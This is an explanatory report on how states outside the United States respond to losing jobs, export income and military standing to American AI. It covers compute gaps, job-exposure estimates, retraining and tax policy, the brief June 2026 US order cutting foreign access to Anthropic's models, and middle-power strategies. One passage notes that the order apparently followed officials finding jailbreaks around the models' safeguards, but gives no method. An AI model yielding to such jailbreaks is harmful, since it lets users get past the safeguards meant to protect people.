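# How states outside the United States respond to economic and military displacement by AI, and whether it raises the risk of war

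## Who is displaced by AI, and what a preventive war is

A few companies in the United States build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier AI. Chinese companies are some months behind. Other countries buy access from these firms, run the models that some of them publish for free download, or build weaker ones at home. Governments outside the United States have two reasons to worry. AI may take over work that their citizens are now paid to do, and it may make their armed forces weaker relative to a rival with better AI. Displacement here means both losses.

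*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that analysts since Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, have treated uneven growth between states as a cause of war. A government that expects its country to be much weaker in five years may prefer to fight now. Whether AI gives any government that motive depends first on which countries have which AI resources.

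### Chips, computing power and models in late 2026

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part to locate because it consists of specialised chips in large buildings. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The rest of the world has less than a fifth.

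Single sites show the same gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

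The gap between Huawei's Horinger site and the largest AI data centre is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028, an increase of about three quarters in eighteen months. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would grow roughly sixfold over the same period.

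China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, because American export controls block sales of the best foreign ones and limit what Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

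The United States does not make most of these chips either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. That makes Taiwan a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that few can provide and others cannot do without. A war over the island would hurt everyone who uses chips, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as the United States.

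The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in compute. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than fourteen. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December in overall capability, and one from February in the skills needed for cyberattacks. These comparisons leave out any models that laboratories have built but not released.

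In early December 2026, no Chinese model ranked in the top ten of the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), explains that the firm revised its test in late October and that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. 祁 thinks the new test is fairer because it gives more weight to long, difficult work in software and science. 祁 also suspects that American companies are pulling ahead because their AI now helps to build its successors.

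The fall from fourth place to twelfth caused by a change of test is relevant to the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. An official in Beijing could read the figures above as a stable lag of half a year or as the start of a permanent defeat.

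The frontier of AI capability has risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year, Epoch AI reports. At the faster pace, a seven-month lag comes to about eight points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

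### China, Russia and the middle powers

China is the only state that could plausibly take the lead from the United States. It has its own AI companies and chip industry, a very large army and several hundred nuclear warheads. It therefore stands to lose a realistic chance at first place, which no other country has. How much Chinese leaders care about taking the lead is less clear than American debate suggests. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, the far more capable AI that might follow.

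Russia has no AI company near the frontier, and its standing as a great power rests largely on nuclear weapons. It relies for protection on its second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear first strike with a devastating one of its own. A somewhat better American language model would not weaken that capability, but an AI system that could track Russian submarines and mobile missile launchers would. Experts disagree about whether such a tracking system is possible.

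Middle powers are the largest and most mixed group. They have real economic, technological or military weight, but none can match the United States or China on its own. Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Canada have American security guarantees, but India does not. Few middle powers have much compute. Epoch AI found, in data from May 2025, that Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in AI computing, though they used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing.

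In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that these governments want an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as energy, chips or talent, and hope that using AI across an economy will matter as much as inventing it. Segal doubts that this will be enough. If frontier models continue to need huge amounts of power and capital, and if AI also speeds up AI development, countries that are behind may never catch up.

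Middle powers can benefit from open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run without permission. In the first months of 2026, the best of these trailed the closed frontier by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A middle power can therefore have nearly current AI that nobody can switch off. But it will get the next version only if a foreign company chooses to publish it. That company may well be Chinese, since CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

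### Losing income and losing military weight

Economic displacement works through trade and wages. Suppose a country sells services abroad, such as software maintenance or customer support. Its clients find that an AI system does the work more cheaply and stop renewing their contracts. Wages and tax revenue fall, and the country earns less foreign currency to pay for imports. Part of what the clients used to spend there now goes to the company that runs the AI, which is usually American. A state can suffer this without any hostile act, and while the world as a whole grows richer.

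Military displacement is different because military strength is relative. A country's ships, aircraft and soldiers may be as good as they were last year and still be less effective against a rival whose AI now finds targets faster, steers more drones or breaks into more networks. It therefore matters whose AI improves. On the usual reading, better American AI makes Japan safer and China less safe.

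A country can face economic displacement without military displacement, or the reverse. The Philippines earns a large part of its export income from call centres and other office services, so it is among the countries most exposed to economic displacement. But it has a defence treaty with the United States, so American progress in military AI strengthens its protector. Russia is in nearly the reverse position. It mainly exports oil, gas, metals and grain, and a language model can do few of the jobs in those industries, but its international standing depends on weapons that AI might one day make less effective. India could suffer both losses, because it is a large exporter of software services and has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders and no treaty ally.

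This matters for the risk of war because the state with the strongest grievance may not have the means to act on it. A collapse in call-centre work would give the Philippine government a serious problem at home, but no military attack would bring the contracts back.

### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

International relations scholars have standard terms for how states respond when another state grows much stronger. Balancing means building up power against it, either at home through arms and industry or abroad through alliances with other states that fear it. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger state in return for protection or a share of the gains. Hedging means keeping ties with both the stronger state and its rivals, so that no single wrong choice is disastrous.

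All of these apply to AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is an example of balancing at home. A government that offers American companies land and electricity, and aligns with US export rules in return for chips, is bandwagoning. One that buys American cloud services while its ministries learn to run Chinese open-weight models is hedging. A state's size limits its options: China can try to balance alone, most middle powers could do so only together, and a small service exporter can realistically only bandwagon or hedge.

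None of these lists includes war, and most states that fall behind never start one. But balancing usually means arming, and a rival may see that as preparation to attack.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes its enemy is about to strike. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked, but Israel justified striking first by saying that war was days away.

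A preventive attack is meant to stop a more distant threat. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Iraq had not yet started up. No Iraqi attack was imminent, but Israel feared that the reactor would eventually produce material for nuclear weapons and that a strike would then be harder or impossible. The reasoning behind every preventive attack is "better now than later". This holds only if the rising state cannot credibly promise to leave the other alone once it is stronger, which theorists call the commitment problem.

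Almost any attack on an AI programme would be preventive. Suppose a government learned that a rival was two weeks from completing a superintelligent system and bombed the data centre. The strike would still be preventive, because the test is whether the rival is about to attack, and a rival that is training a model is not. The distinction matters legally because many international lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a future capability.

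Some attacks also fall short of war. Researchers who count wars commonly require sustained combat between states with at least a thousand battle deaths, and the Osirak raid came nowhere near that. Sabotage does damage covertly or deniably, usually with few or no deaths. The best-known case is the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010 and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Coercion uses threats or pressure to change what another government does, but leaves the decision with that government. AI offers new means of coercion. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules, and the cut-off of foreign access in June 2026 showed how exposed such states are.

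Sabotage and coercion can lead to war if the victim retaliates, but they can also replace war if a government gets what it wants without an invasion or an air campaign. A forecast that AI will bring "conflict" may mean sabotage, coercion or war, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

How will states outside the United States respond in the coming years when AI reduces their income or military power? And will those responses, or the fear behind them, make war more likely?

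## What governments have done about lost jobs and export income

AI built abroad can reduce a country's domestic employment and tax revenue as well as its service exports. Companies at home may buy an AI service and employ fewer people. The money they spend on it goes to a foreign supplier, so profits that the government used to tax now arise in another country.

Governments can do more about some of these losses than others. The Philippines can make it expensive for a company in Manila to dismiss people, but it cannot make an American bank keep its help desk there. It could try to tax the American company whose AI replaces the help desk, though the US government has often threatened tariffs on countries that do this.

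### A fall in the price of outsourced work

India sells more outsourced work than any other country. Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026) cites estimates by the Dutch bank ING that software services earn India about $205 billion a year from abroad, or 5.2% of GDP, and support about 5.8 million workers.

Suppose AI lowers the cost of this work and competition pushes the price down by 40%. If clients ordered as much as before, India's revenue would fall from $205 billion a year to $123 billion. But lower prices usually bring in more orders, and if clients bought 30% more, revenue would be about $160 billion. If Indian firms paid a tenth of that to an American provider for the AI model, about $144 billion would stay in India. The country would then have lost $61 billion a year, or 1.5% of GDP.

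Each worker now brings in about $35,000. If the firms still need that much per worker after paying for AI, they can employ 4.1 million people, 1.7 million fewer than now. Losing $61 billion of foreign earnings would also more than triple India's current-account deficit, which was about 0.6% of GDP in the fiscal year 2024–25.

These percentages are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much orders grow. With the same price cut and AI fee, orders would have to grow by 85% for India to earn as much as before. Nobody knows how much more software the world would buy at 60% of today's price, so economists who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether India gains or loses.

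### How many jobs AI could affect

Economists try to estimate the damage in advance by measuring exposure, the share of jobs in which AI could technically do much of the work, though an exposed job may still exist in ten years.

*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to estimate across countries which jobs generative AI could replace or assist. It uses an index from Poland's National Research Institute and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. To build the index, researchers scored how far generative AI could do each of nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI models. Each occupation then gets two numbers, the average score of its tasks and the spread around that average. AI could replace a clerk if nearly all of the clerk's tasks score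 high, but it is more likely to help with part of the job if some score high and others low. Gmyrek and colleagues then used labour surveys to count how many people do each job in each country.

The World Bank uses the same index and separates the two outcomes in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The National (2026) quotes an older International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate, which is much higher because it includes every job that AI will affect, for better or worse.

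| Estimate by | What it counts | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues | All jobs with exposure to generative AI | about 32% (high-income) | about 15% (low-income) |
| World Bank | Jobs at risk of automation | 14.2% (high-income) | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) |
| World Bank | Jobs that AI could make more productive | 18.7% (high-income) | 16.2% (low- and middle-income) |
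| IMF, in The National | Jobs that AI will affect in any way | 60% (advanced economies) | about 40% (whole world) |

By these figures, poor countries are less exposed than rich ones because fewer of their people work in offices. But their office jobs are among their best jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that clerical work gave many people in today's rich countries, especially women, a way into steady employment, and that AI may prevent it from doing the same in poorer countries.

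In poor countries, the benefits may also arrive later than the harm, because people whose jobs AI could automate usually have an internet connection, while many of those whose work it could improve do not. But the index probably overstates the effect in these countries. Generative AI mainly affects analytical work, and skills surveys show that workers there do less of it than people with the same job title in rich countries.

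National averages can also hide a country's dependence on a single industry. According to The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026), about six million Indians work in information technology, only around 1% of the workforce. The Philippines relies on outsourcing even more. Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, puts the industry at 7.4% of GDP in 2023. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also set themselves up as regional exporters of services. By contrast, farming and factory work, the jobs least exposed to AI, still dominate employment in Ethiopia and Vietnam.

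That could change if AI becomes able to do manual work. The World Bank projects that a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed to AI in 2035 if the technology progresses moderately, and more than half if it can also do routine physical tasks.

### Measured losses so far

Actual losses are much smaller than the exposure figures, and most of the evidence comes from job advertisements. The World Bank studied online job advertisements from 2021 to 2025 in 84 economies. In high-income countries, advertisements for work that AI can easily replace fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the other countries, the fall was much smaller and could not be reliably distinguished from no change.

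Signs that AI is reducing hiring are clearer in South Asia. The World Bank studied about 196,000 firms and found that hiring slowed after ChatGPT's release. Firms with high exposure to AI cut their job advertisements by 1.6% relative to firms with low exposure. Local branches of multinationals cut more, presumably because they can easily move work across borders. Monthly listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace. A study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found losses concentrated in entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and the richer cities.

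Job advertisements can fall without layoffs, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates and shrink slowly as people leave. This fits The Economist's report from India, where the industry is surviving but many graduates are having a harder time.

Export income has not fallen. Business Standard reports that India's digitally delivered exports have grown by 45% since 2022, compared with 32% worldwide. Deepali Bhargava, ING's head of research for Asia-Pacific, calls fears of disruption in India and the Philippines "premature" and thinks that AI is changing which work clients send abroad without reducing the total. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, and that employment was still rising in late 2026.

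Bhargava is right about the period these figures cover, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years. Outsourcing contracts often run for several years, so a client who decides today that AI can do the work may keep paying until the contract ends. Research on offshoring is also mixed. The World Bank cites some studies in which AI increased the work that companies sent to developing countries, others that found no effect, and others in which freelancers on online platforms lost business.

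### India and the Philippines

India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, requires an employer who makes a worker redundant to pay 15 days' wages towards that worker's retraining. Parliament did not write the code with AI in mind, but it covers some of the jobs lost to AI. The payment is too small to retrain a payroll clerk as a data analyst.

Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the association of Indian technology companies, has asked the government for more help, through a scheme that would support firms for an initial three years as they change over to AI services. The Indian government normally presents its budget in February, so it had not answered the request in early December 2026.

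Newsbytes.PH's *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (2026) reports on a Philippine bill that would require employers to give six months' notice before dismissing people because of AI, to try retraining them first, and to pay more to those they still dismiss. Senator Erwin Tulfo filed the bill in November 2026, and it is not law. It would help employees of a profitable company that is automating its own office much more than workers in a call centre whose American client has cancelled the contract, because the call centre would then have little money for notice periods or severance pay. Ferrer criticises Philippine AI bills more generally for trying to regulate an AI economy that the country does not have.

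Philippine outsourcing companies are trying to take on harder work. Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of their association, said in September 2026 that the industry's plan for 2028 gives priority to AI skills and better-paid services over adding staff (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). That makes sense if routine customer service loses its value, as the World Bank and Philippine government studies both expect (Asian Journal, *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says*, 2026). But call-center workers who handle routine questions may not be able to do the harder work, and India is competing for it too.

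### China, South Korea and Japan

China is in a different position because it builds its own AI. The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so when a Chinese worker loses a job to AI, the AI's supplier is usually Chinese and the money paid for it stays in the country.

China is pushing hard for AI adoption while trying to limit dismissals. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027. The guidelines also direct officials to assess the risk to employment and favour applications that create jobs, but they give workers no enforceable rights.

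Workers have to rely on ordinary labour law. In December 2025 the Beijing authorities published an arbitration case about a man who had collected map data by hand until his company switched to AI and dismissed him. Chinese law allows dismissal when a major change in objective circumstances makes a contract impossible to carry out. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own business choice, so the dismissal was unlawful. On this reasoning, employers should offer workers retraining or another post before replacing them with AI. The decision does not protect graduates whom companies never hire.

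South Korea and Japan have ageing populations, and both governments see AI largely as a way to make up for missing workers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, promotes the industry and sets safety duties but does little to protect jobs. The government proposed about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in its 2026 budget, roughly triple the previous year's amount. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 encourages AI research and use and imposes no fines. Japan made its largest retraining promise, one trillion yen over five years, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

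### The European Union, Britain and the limits of retraining

The EU's Globalisation Adjustment Fund can pay to help workers retrain and look for jobs after a restructuring, and a 2021 regulation explicitly covers job losses caused by technological change. A member state can normally apply once at least 200 people have lost their jobs. That rule suits a car plant closure, but it fits AI badly if most of the damage comes from hiring freezes, because a thousand firms that each hire three fewer graduates will never reach the threshold. The European Commission also announced about €1 billion for AI adoption in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025.

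Britain announced in June 2025 that it would train 7.5 million workers to use AI by 2030, with Google and Microsoft among its partners. The target, agreed with industry, gave workers no legal right to training.

Nearly every government offers retraining, but it works only if employers want the new skills. According to the IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026), one in ten job advertisements in advanced economies asks for at least one new skill, compared with one in twenty in emerging markets. The gap is wider for AI skills. The World Bank found that the share of jobs involving them was more than five times as large in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. The IMF's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026) therefore recommends education and retraining where employers are short of skills. Where plenty of people already have the skills, it recommends helping firms to innovate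 and borrow so that they can hire them. Retraining alone will leave trained people unemployed in those countries.

Income support is weakest in developing countries, where people may need it most. The World Bank notes that few workers there have social insurance, and that most people who train in mid-career pay for the training themselves or have an employer who pays.

### Taxing the foreign supplier

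A tax on foreign technology companies could pay for some of this. France introduced a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2019, and Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020. Lawmakers designed both for advertising, online marketplaces and similar businesses before chatbot subscriptions existed, so a tax on AI subscriptions would need new rules.

Such a tax would also need a government willing to risk a dispute with the United States. India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, while it was seeking a US trade deal. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The Philippines is unlikely to keep such a tax if Canada could not.

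In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the United States can tax AI developers and pay the people who lose out, while a middle power may lose its office jobs without being able to do either. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* also argues that the tax base that grows with AI revenue is American.

### The case for fast adoption

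Leicht has also co-written the best-known argument for what middle powers should do instead. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, advise these countries to stop worrying about a race to build frontier AI that they were never going to win. Leicht and Ball write that middle powers cannot decide whether AI gets built, but they have working industries and civil services that AI could improve, which the poorest countries often lack. They therefore think middle powers should compete to be best at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

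McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern defend a similar view in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They think that a model close to the best available is good enough for nearly everything outside a few military uses, and that a hospital or shipyard gains far more from using AI in its daily work than from having the best model. Since Britain and Canada are each too small to bargain well alone, they propose that the two countries buy and test AI together and recognise the same standards.

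There is decent evidence that adopting AI makes firms more productive. The World Bank cites a study of 12,000 European firms in which AI raised labour productivity by an average of 4% between 2019 and 2024. It also calculates that, for developing countries, the speed of adoption will matter more over the next decade than the speed of technical progress.

But adoption deepens dependence. A tax office that has rebuilt its work around an American model has more to lose from a cut-off than one that still employs its clerks. Leicht himself predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in May 2026 that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective, and the cut-off of foreign users came a month later. Leicht and Ball leave open what kind of contract or institution could guarantee access, which is a large gap in a strategy that relies on imports.

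Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers pool what they need in bulk and keep control over how critical sectors such as health care and transport use AI. An essay from the research group Forethought advises them to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. The World Bank warns against relying on a single supplier. Some governments have gone further and paid for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing power they control themselves.

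Faster adoption may also destroy jobs sooner. The World Bank believes developing countries have so far lost fewer jobs to AI than rich ones partly because their firms use less of it. If so, a government that succeeds with Leicht and Ball's strategy should expect more job losses, at least at first.

How much job losses count against fast adoption depends on who the customers are. A country whose accountants and clerks mainly serve domestic firms can slow the losses by adopting AI slowly, though its productivity will be lower. An exporter can't, because if an Indian firm refuses to use AI, its American client can switch to a competitor that does, or run the model itself. For India and the Philippines, fast adoption is probably the only way to keep much of the business, even though it means fewer workers per contract.

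Adoption also does not solve the tax problem. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that, by default, countries without frontier models get all the risks of AI and few of the benefits. As a fallback, he suggests that each country work out what will stay scarce when intelligence is abundant, and sell that. As the host, Tom Reed, summarises it, the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to build up its own industry and cut the others out.

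### Job loss as a grievance between states

None of the laws, budgets and bills above treats AI job loss as a hostile act by another country. The closest thing to an international quarrel over this work is an ordinary trade dispute. According to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026), the Philippines and India were preparing in June to resist American plans to restrict call centre outsourcing. Diplomats know how to negotiate over a deliberate policy like this, but no government makes the decision when a client in Chicago replaces a call centre with software. The call centre's own government may also be reluctant to confront the country whose AI its remaining exporters need.

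Analysts warn that the loss of jobs and export income could lead to violence. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that desperate middle powers might block exports of chipmaking machines, regulate AI so heavily that it earns less, or even sabotage data centres. He cites Weimar Germany and recent Russian aggression as examples of what can follow rapid national decline. Both comparisons are loose, because Germany had lost a world war and Russia had lost an empire. Scholars also disagree about whether economic shocks cause war.

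The Philippines depends on call centres and controls no part of the AI supply chain that the United States could not do without. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, does not depend on call centres.

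## What governments have done about dependence on foreign AI

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 for selected organisations and Fable 5, a more limited version, for the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to either. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

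Anthropic said that the government had not explained its security concern in any detail (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026) and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The concern was apparently about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026), and *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) gives the same reason for the order. But a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The department probably restricted access by nationality because export law, the quickest tool it had, works that way.

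The US government also put pressure on OpenAI. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the stronger claim that the government barred a public release.

The controls lasted eighteen days. In late June Anthropic got permission to bring back Mythos 5 for some users, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Fortune reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Information Age, an Australian technology magazine,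 reported that only certain US organisations had Mythos back. That left Australia, one of the closest US allies, without it.

Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced Mythos access for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. In Canada, Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the ban had shocked the technology industry. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that foreign governments are scrambling to respond, though many have yet to make serious moves.

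Foreign ministries lost access as a side effect of a dispute between an American company and the US government. None of the reasons given for the order concerned anything an ally had done, so good relations with Washington would not have protected the ministries.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the best AI will improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap ones. Both are still unknown, and combining them gives four scenarios.

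| Progress | Gap | Carnegie's name | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Control something the United States needs and trade it for access |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Get into the group of allies that receives the best models |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Reorganise the economy quickly around models that anyone can get |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Compete at using AI well |

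In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy. China falls further behind because the laboratories block distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers) and US chip controls keep working. As models gain cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, American security agencies push to limit who can use them. The public loses access, though some allied agencies may keep it.

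Losing access to frontier models does much less harm if open-weight models are nearly as good, because a ministry can switch to one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, while the frontier was rising by 14 points a year on its capability index. That is a gap of roughly five points. If progress doubled in speed and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would exceed nine points. A country could therefore face a much larger capability gap while its officials still reported a four-month delay.

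Governments can also widen the gap between the best AI models and those that foreign companies can use. For eighteen days in June, a government order, rather than a technical lead, kept French companies from using the best model in existence.

Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend looking for a chokepoint because it has value in almost every scenario, and most value in the worst ones. They cite two investments that succeeded, Taiwan's in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s, but they chose both with hindsight. Japan also invested heavily, starting in 1982, in a "fifth generation" of computers that would run artificial intelligence, and ended the programme a decade later with little commercial result.

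### National models and national computing power

The most common response to dependence is to fund AI development at home. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build a Korean foundation model and planned to eliminate them in stages until about two remained. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because part of Naver's model came from Qwen, a family of open-weight models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver could have kept running the Qwen component without anyone's permission because Qwen's weights are open, but the judges wanted a model that a Korean team had trained from scratch.

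India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing power in the same year, and Britain created a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million in 2025. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a larger fund of €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and in April it said it wanted up to five of them.

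Even the European plan is small next to what American companies already have. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, roughly what recent Nvidia chips do, one gigafactory's 100,000 chips would equal about 250,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, by Cottier and Bye's estimates. All five gigafactories together would roughly match Colossus 2, which will probably no longer be the largest site by the time they open.

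Sums like these are too small to develop frontier models, but they can pay for a fallback if foreign access is lost. If Washington cut off access to Fable, a tax office that depended on it would stop work, while one with a mediocre model on its own servers could continue more slowly. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for sovereign AI in this broad sense, meaning the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests.

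Chinese commentators have called European AI sovereignty an illusion, and they have a point about hardware. A French model in a French data centre still runs on chips designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese one. The US government can block further deliveries, but it can't easily disable chips that are already installed. Those chips might stay useful for around five years, so domestic computing power protects well against an interruption like June's but poorly against a long embargo.

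### A shared frontier project

Leicht, who wants middle powers to adopt AI quickly, has also proposed that a group of allied democracies build its own frontier models. He told Reed they could do it for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or around 0.6% of the combined GDP of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. He compares the project to a warplane, which a country buys without expecting to earn its money back.

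The organisation would work like a private AI company, largely free from its sponsors' control. Each government would appoint one senior official to help politicians and engineers understand each other. The organisation would hire top engineers from existing laboratories, give them enormous computing power and let them work without interference.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with the paper that Leicht and Ball published with the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, in which they told middle powers that they were never going to win the AI race. Both positions can be right only if a middle power can benefit from a frontier model without having the best one. That is plausible for a country that fears being cut off from foreign AI, though $500 billion is a lot to pay for the second- or third-best model.

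Leicht expects the United States to try to stop such a project. It could impose tariffs, share less intelligence, block exports of Nvidia chips or withdraw the American coding agents that the project's engineers would rely on. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening to slow or divert supplies that the American chip industry needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. The project would therefore depend on its members being willing to use their control over these supplies together while the United States pressed each of them separately.

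Gideon Rachman, the foreign affairs columnist of the *Financial Times*, is sceptical of a joint AI project among the middle powers. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, France has wanted independence from Washington since de Gaulle, and India has no alliance with the United States. If the United States offered one member guaranteed access to its models in return for leaving, the others would have to pay more for a weaker project, and the next such offer would be more tempting.

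Airbus, which European governments founded in 1970, shows that they can build a rival to an American industry, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Leicht's coalition would have four years, in a field where the leader moves much faster than Boeing did.

### Siding with Washington or running Chinese models

A cheaper option is to be useful to the United States. Forethought argues that liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have bargaining power because the United States needs their help to beat China. In its view, it is unclear which of the two great powers would reach superintelligence first or win the industrial boom that followed. It says the allies should help the American side and insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return.

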